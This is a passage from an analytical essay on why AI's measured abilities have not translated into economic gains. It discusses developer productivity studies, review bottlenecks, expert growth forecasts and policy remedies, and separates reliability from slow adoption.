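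The company was unusually well suited to the study because it set no limit on the use of commercial AI coding tools and gave the researchers records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The estimates cover the 564 who were active in at least three months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

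That increase includes changes that affected everyone at the company. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, which allows for these changes, is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The size remains uncertain because the estimated average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower estimates was compatible with no effect.

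In the preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and continued to rise as she used it more. The later gains may have come from practice, as the lag explanation predicts, or from better AI, since Anthropic released three new models during the same months.

He and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each release while allowing for how much each developer had already used AI. Taken literally, the results imply that Sonnet 4.5 reduced output by 12%, Opus 4.5 reduced it by another 19%, and Opus 4.6 then raised it by 85%. The researchers also applied their method to a fictional release dated August 2025, when no new model had come out. They estimated that it had reduced output by 21%, more than either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5.

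The method failed because AI use was rising steeply throughout the company as the new models arrived. He and his colleagues doubt that records of which model each developer used would have fixed the problem, because developers adopted each release over several months while their own AI use was also growing. They consider the link between practice and output more trustworthy, but it is still only an association, since a productive developer accumulates more AI-written code by producing more code overall.

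### Where the extra code goes

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more value. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an automated reviewer examined 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but the share undone is a crude measure of quality that misses many faults.

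He et al. left the effects of the new review process in their estimate because they consider it part of how adoption pays off. This is reasonable, but the estimate of 1.46 therefore combines the effect of using AI with that of reorganising the work. The effect also depended on the setting, with adoption raising output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

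Demirer and colleagues found that developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. The developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The researchers think human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, holds back the later stages of development.

They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human work is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI output can't make up for a lack of human work at all, and 0.25 means that it does so poorly. A simplified version of their model shows the consequences. If code and human work both start at 1 and matter equally, then

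output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3, but the equal weights are invented. If the amount of code rises by 180%, output rises by 24%. If human work doubles instead, output rises by 21%. If both happen, output rises by 127%, so most of the increase comes from the interaction between the two. Without more human work, even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%.

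This bottleneck doesn't clearly belong to either explanation of the usefulness gap. A firm could ease it by training more reviewers, or an AI company could ease it by building a model whose code needs less review. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect future gains to depend on both better models and the spread of AI to the later stages of the work.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the resulting software. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of four large marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. These possibilities are close to the two usual explanations of the usefulness gap, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish between them.

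### When shares make sense

Each of these studies estimates the effect of changing one factor while the others stay at particular levels. METR's first trial varied whether developers used AI, but only with early-2025 models on established projects. Kim and colleagues' experiment with start-ups varied the training founders received, while every firm had access to frontier models. Adding these results together can't explain the whole gap, because the studies held the other factors at different levels.

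A better experiment would randomly give some firms an older model and others a newer one, and help half the firms in each group reorganise their work. This would measure the interaction between model and reorganisation and show which improvements a firm needs, but it still wouldn't determine whether to attribute that interaction to overstated test scores or to slow adoption.

Shares do make sense when changing one factor would not affect the decision, whether or not the other changes. Suppose integration costs an insurer $10 a claim and could cost $5. The insurer needs a system that is right at least 82% of the time at the higher cost and 81% at the lower. Its system scores 90% on a test but is right only 70% of the time in use. The insurer would reject that system at either cost, and would adopt it at either cost if it were right 90% of the time. Missing ability therefore accounts for all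 of the missing adoption, and Shapley's rule gives the same answer.

A legal ban can be an equally clear case, because a forbidden use stays forbidden however reliable the system is. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits using AI to make therapeutic decisions. If a system would otherwise be worth using, the ban accounts for all of the missing adoption. If the system is also too unreliable, lifting the ban achieves nothing by itself, and the situation resembles the first insurer's. The case is also clear only if the ban doesn't depend on reliability. If legislators prohibited AI therapy because chatbots gave dangerous advice, they may repeal the law when the chatbots improve.

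The gap can also be divided into shares when the effects add up. In GDPval's estimate for a single attempt, halving the review time saves 54.5 minutes per task, raising the model's success rate from 39% to 70% saves about 125 minutes, and neither saving depends on the other. They add up because the calculation assumes that the expert tries the model on every task. If she can choose not to use it, there is a threshold again, and the two improvements may interact.

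Researchers can divide the gap more safely over a period too short for ability and adoption to affect each other. In the six-month trial with 7,137 office workers, the way workers handled their email had little time to influence the next model. But six months was also too short to show whether the companies would reorganise, which is the slow part of diffusion. A manager can use short-term shares to decide what to fix this quarter, but an economist can't rely on them to explain why AI has delivered less than expected over five years, because over that time the use of AI also affects which of its faults developers find and fix.

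## How confusing the two explanations distorts debate

Few people who argue about AI try to estimate how much of the usefulness gap comes from overstated test scores and how much from slow adoption. They usually treat one piece of evidence, such as sales figures or a test score, as settling which explanation is right. Even accurate evidence can mislead them when ability and adoption affect each other.

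### What low use shows

In November 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that fast gains in mathematics and programming need not change society much in the near term. He wrote that AI isn't gaining much traction in most other jobs, and that AI companies' revenue has "plateaued" far below what could justify current spending.

The latest available figures don't show a plateau. If the reports from Reuters and Axios are right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Growth may have stopped since then, but a few flat weeks would hardly be a plateau. Hanson's point about spending is better supported. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta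 spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, based on plans for 2025. That is over twice what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earn now. The comparison is rough, because the spending is by different companies and data centres last for years.

Even a real plateau in use would be weak evidence of low ability, because the strength of that evidence depends on how long people have had to adopt the technology. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI is equally likely to be able or unable to do most office work. If it is unable, use will certainly stay low. If it is able, slow adoption by firms still leaves a 95% chance of low use after one year and a 30% chance after ten. Seeing low use after one year would then raise the probability that AI is unable from 50% to only 51%, while seeing it after ten years would raise it to 77%. No current model has been on sale for anything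 like ten years.

Hanson also notes that programmers' total pay (their number times their wages) has not noticeably risen. He thinks economists would clearly predict a rise if AI made programmers much more productive. But that prediction depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. If AI doubles what a programmer produces and halves the price of each feature, total pay rises only if customers buy more than twice as many features. One of Hanson's readers replied that firms hadn't yet gone through a single annual review or hiring plan since they began adapting to coding agents. Flat pay could therefore mean that the tools are poor, that customers don't buy much more software when it gets cheaper, or that firms are slow to adapt.

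Hanson doesn't rely on low use alone. He finds it plausible that AI learns mathematics and programming faster because the results are easy to verify. He also bets that cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware, not a few general tricks for learning, so an AI that excelled at mathematics wouldn't learn other jobs much faster. This is a reason to expect AI to lack abilities outside programming, and low use there is some evidence that it does. Hanson also prefers policies that don't depend on his estimates, such as making AI companies insure themselves against disasters for about $100 billion per event.

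OpenAI makes the opposite mistake when it uses GDPval scores to measure its capability overhang. The scores are good evidence that the models can do a lot of useful work when someone briefs them well, but they don't show that adoption is the only thing missing where nobody briefs them well.

Another of Hanson's readers blamed institutions for the lack of broad productivity gains. If an AI rewrote shared code to run three times faster, the reader argued, colleagues might still reject it because they would have to understand the changes and trust the AI. But the same reader said that AI largely lacks the autonomy and lasting memory needed to push improvements through an organisation. Those are limits of the AI itself, and institutional change would not remove them.

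### Forecasts that no result can refute

Someone who can choose between the two explanations after seeing the evidence can defend almost any forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect AI to spread quickly cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, as evidence of unusually fast adoption. When economic statistics show little effect, the same people reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, and that today's figures are weak evidence about future systems that could solve their own deployment problems. Each of these claims may be true, but together they let people count fast adoption in favour of the forecast without counting slow results against it.

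People who doubt that AI will have large effects soon can do the same. Hanson mentions a recent report that Anthropic's rate of improvement on key measures had roughly doubled. He lists how others explain this away: it was a one-time jump, the benchmarks are saturating, developers are training towards the measures, or Anthropic has moved computing power to a different kind of training. Some even read it as a sign of diminishing returns. If use then rises too, a doubter can call that use shallow.

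The reply that use is shallow is sometimes right. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short for ChatGPT's users to have changed how they work. They add that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. It is also legitimate to change one's explanation because circumstances have changed, though not just to save a forecast. A firm may reject AI one year because the tool makes too many mistakes, and the next year because its lawyers haven't approved a better one.

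To avoid this, a forecaster has to make separate predictions about ability and use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, did so in his 2021 forecast *What 2026 looks like*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast with one of them. Because he had predicted both, his critics could judge each set of predictions separately.

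A fixed prediction has to specify the task, the setup, the required reliability, the cost, the measure of use and the dates. For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of 2028 an AI system will settle at least 95% of routine car-insurance claims correctly, for less than it costs to pay a person. A named auditor would check this at insurers that had no part in developing the system. The forecaster might also predict that three years later, a quarter of large insurers will settle most such claims without human review. If the system fails the audit, the forecaster was wrong about ability, whatever the insurers do. If it passes but fewer insurers use it than predicted, she was wrong about adoption rather than ability.

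Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. These predictions are easier to refute than their general thesis, which they say seems "almost tautological" to many readers. But the wording leaves room for dispute. If a chatbot raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, critics could argue about whether the donors had acted against their self-interest. The human forecasters are also allowed to use simple automated tools, so someone has to decide which tools count as simple.

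Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments can commit to automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single result causing a dramatic change in policy, and experts dispute what such results mean. Sarma and colleagues still give examples of results that should make people who expect slow progress reconsider, such as an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Both examples concern what AI can do, so someone who expects slow adoption would need a separate test.

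### Disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in "AI as Normal Technology" afterwards and inferred that some of it came from people who had moved towards their view. They called this strange because they expect slow economic effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day should change how many people agree with them. They also questioned how good people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their minds.

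In any case, they don't think GPT-5 was a failure. They see it as part of a shift from building models to building products, and note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sometimes said the aim was usability rather than a leap in ability. The automatic switch that got far more people to use thinking models fits this shift. OpenAI has also begun sending engineers to work with customers, such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that give personalised advice about pesticides. People who judged GPT-5 only by its abilities may have overlooked an improvement in adoption.

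If adoption depends on reliability, slower improvement in AI's abilities should make people expect its economic effects to come later. Suppose a firm needs a system that gets 92% of tasks right, and the best one gets 80%. If reliability rises by four percentage points a year, the system becomes worth using in three years. At two points a year, the firm waits six years, even though its lawyers, staff and budget are the same. So a reader who saw GPT-5 as evidence of slower progress had a reason to expect later economic effects.

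She also had a reason to become slightly more confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because they admit that it is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to build better AI systems. Suppose she gives the thesis an 80% chance of being right without this self-improvement and a 30% chance with it. If she thinks self-improvement is 20% likely, her overall confidence is 70%. If GPT-5 leads her to lower that 20% to 15%, her confidence rises to 72.5%.

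The disappointed readers were therefore partly right about the connection between ability and adoption, but wrong if they took GPT-5 as proof that AI had stalled. By September 2026, AI had gone on to solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A reader who had moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view only because she expected a stall should have moved back.

### Counting the same years twice

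People who expect slow adoption often point to earlier technologies. Hanson expects that even an AI that rapidly improved itself at mathematics and programming would take decades to spread through much of the world economy, and says economists have seen this pattern before. Sarma and colleagues put the delay for electricity in American factories at two to four decades.

Such delays don't measure adoption alone, because the technologies improved as they spread. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that dial-up internet was slow and expensive in the 1990s, with few websites to visit, so people who had it didn't use it much. They used it more as prices fell, connections got faster and more material appeared online. The delay between the first home connections and heavy use therefore partly reflects the time it took for the internet to improve.

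A forecaster who confuses the two explanations can double-count the time a technology needs to improve. Suppose an earlier technology took 20 years to raise productivity. Engineers spent the first 8 years making it good enough, and firms spent the next 12 reorganising around it. The forecaster thinks AI needs 3 more years to become reliable. If she adds those 3 years to the full 20, she gets 23. But the 20 years already include 8 years of improvement, so she should add 3 to 12, which gives 15.

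The opposite error is to count neither period of improvement. Another forecaster might subtract the 8 years because they belonged to the old technology, but forget that AI still needs 3 years to improve. He would predict 12 years, which is 3 too few.

The answer of 15 also assumes that firms started to reorganise only when the technology was ready, but they may have started earlier. Suppose that improvement took 8 years and reorganisation took 17, with an overlap of 5, for the same total of 20 years. Subtracting the 8 years of improvement from that total would leave only 12 years for reorganisation, because firms were also reorganising during 5 of those 8 years. If AI needs 3 years of improvement and firms again need 17 to reorganise, the forecast is 17 years if all the improvement happens during the reorganisation, and 20 if firms wait for it to finish. So a forecaster needs to know how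 much the two periods overlapped, as well as how long each one lasted.

Hanson thinks the delay will come partly from AI having to learn each new kind of work, so his comparison with the past can reasonably include improvement without counting it twice. Hybrid corn is a better parallel for this than electricity, because breeders had to develop new seed for each region. Adding more time to Hanson's decades for AI to learn other jobs would count that learning twice. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long as electricity did, since software spreads almost instantly and capable systems might help with their own deployment.

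### What experts disagree about

Experts' forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which GDP growth reaches as much as 18% a year. The article begins its account of the dispute with the question of which jobs AI can automate. Cunningham had similarly concluded in a 2025 analysis of such disagreements that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

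Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted the economic effects of each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents.

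On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues then divided up the variance of these forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. So nearly all of the disagreement was about AI's effects rather than its abilities.

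That 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect AI to have little effect on growth by 2030. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median growth forecast is 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, so shifting that 13.3-point difference in probability from the moderate scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. If they expected 20% growth under rapid progress, the same shift would raise it by 2.3 points. Disagreement about AI's ability therefore affects growth forecasts much more among people who think that ability will transform the economy. Karger's and Cunningham's results could both be right if they describe different groups of people.

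The scenarios also combine office work, research and robotics. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may therefore imagine different capabilities, and the calculation would count some of that difference as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because respondents' written explanations described broadly similar kinds of progress. But only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, and people with the most extreme views about AI may be missing.

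Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an ability as achieved only if an AI system could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people. This definition makes reliability part of ability, which removes one source of confusion. In the rapid scenario, then, AI is already cheap and reliable by 2030. Yet the economists gave adoption lags and historical patterns among their reasons for expecting moderate growth. If they took the whole lag from an earlier technology, they included years of improvement that the scenario assumes have already happened. Regulation and infrastructure could still cause delays, and the economists may have excluded those years of improvement, but the forecasts alone don't show whether they did.

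Better models of how AI ability leads to economic effects would help with these questions, but Sarma and colleagues say that no existing model has validated parameters, meaning numbers checked against what happened. Even the effect of an AI system's programming ability on programmers' productivity is hard to estimate. Computer scientists usually forecast when an ability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change, so a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct. The RAND review synthesizes other people's work and adds no new measurements, and language models wrote most of its text under human direction. Karger's survey doesn't provide the missing model either, because it records what experts expect and not how well they understand the connection between ability and economic effects.

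### Choosing a remedy

People who want AI to be more useful can promote adoption, improve tests or make the systems more reliable. Any one of these can fail without the others. The insurer, for example, gained nothing from better reliability alone or from cheaper integration alone.

A subsidy can increase adoption without making AI worth using. With the earlier stakes, a firm loses $20 a task by using a system that is right 88% of the time if integration costs $60. If the government pays the firm $30 a task, the firm gains $10 and adopts the system. But taxpayers pay $30 for that $10 gain, so the country still loses $20 a task. The subsidy might be worthwhile if developers learned enough from the firm's use to improve later systems. Otherwise, it would raise adoption without closing the usefulness gap.

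Better tests can prevent bad purchases without improving the systems themselves. Suppose a firm needs a system that is right 92% of the time, and a test correctly shows that the one it is considering is right only 80% of the time. The firm avoids wasting money but still has no system that can do the work. Even a more reliable system can go unused if buyers don't trust the tests that show the improvement, or if the firm's records are too disorganized for the system to find what it needs.

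Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, since a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it. They think governments can adjust employment policy in response to changes in wages, jobs and productivity, which take longer to appear. A government might delay safety measures too long if it treated low business use as evidence of low ability, or start retraining people years too early if it treated high test scores as evidence of imminent job losses. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments should prepare them before the losses arrive.

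Economists can miss how remedies depend on one another when they estimate the effect of each policy separately. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents to predict the effects of six policies, each in isolation. The economists expected a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure, to raise growth the most. None of the six was mainly about improving tests or helping firms reorganise around AI. If better models and reorganisation bring gains only together, forecasters who consider each separately will correctly predict no gain from either, and a government that relies on those forecasts will fund neither.

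A government could learn more from an experiment that varies both models and reorganisation if independent auditors also checked the error rates. Within each group of firms, half of the managers would see the audit results before deciding whether to keep using AI. The trial would cost more than a simple subsidy, but it would show which combination of model and reorganisation makes AI worth using before the government pays for it everywhere.
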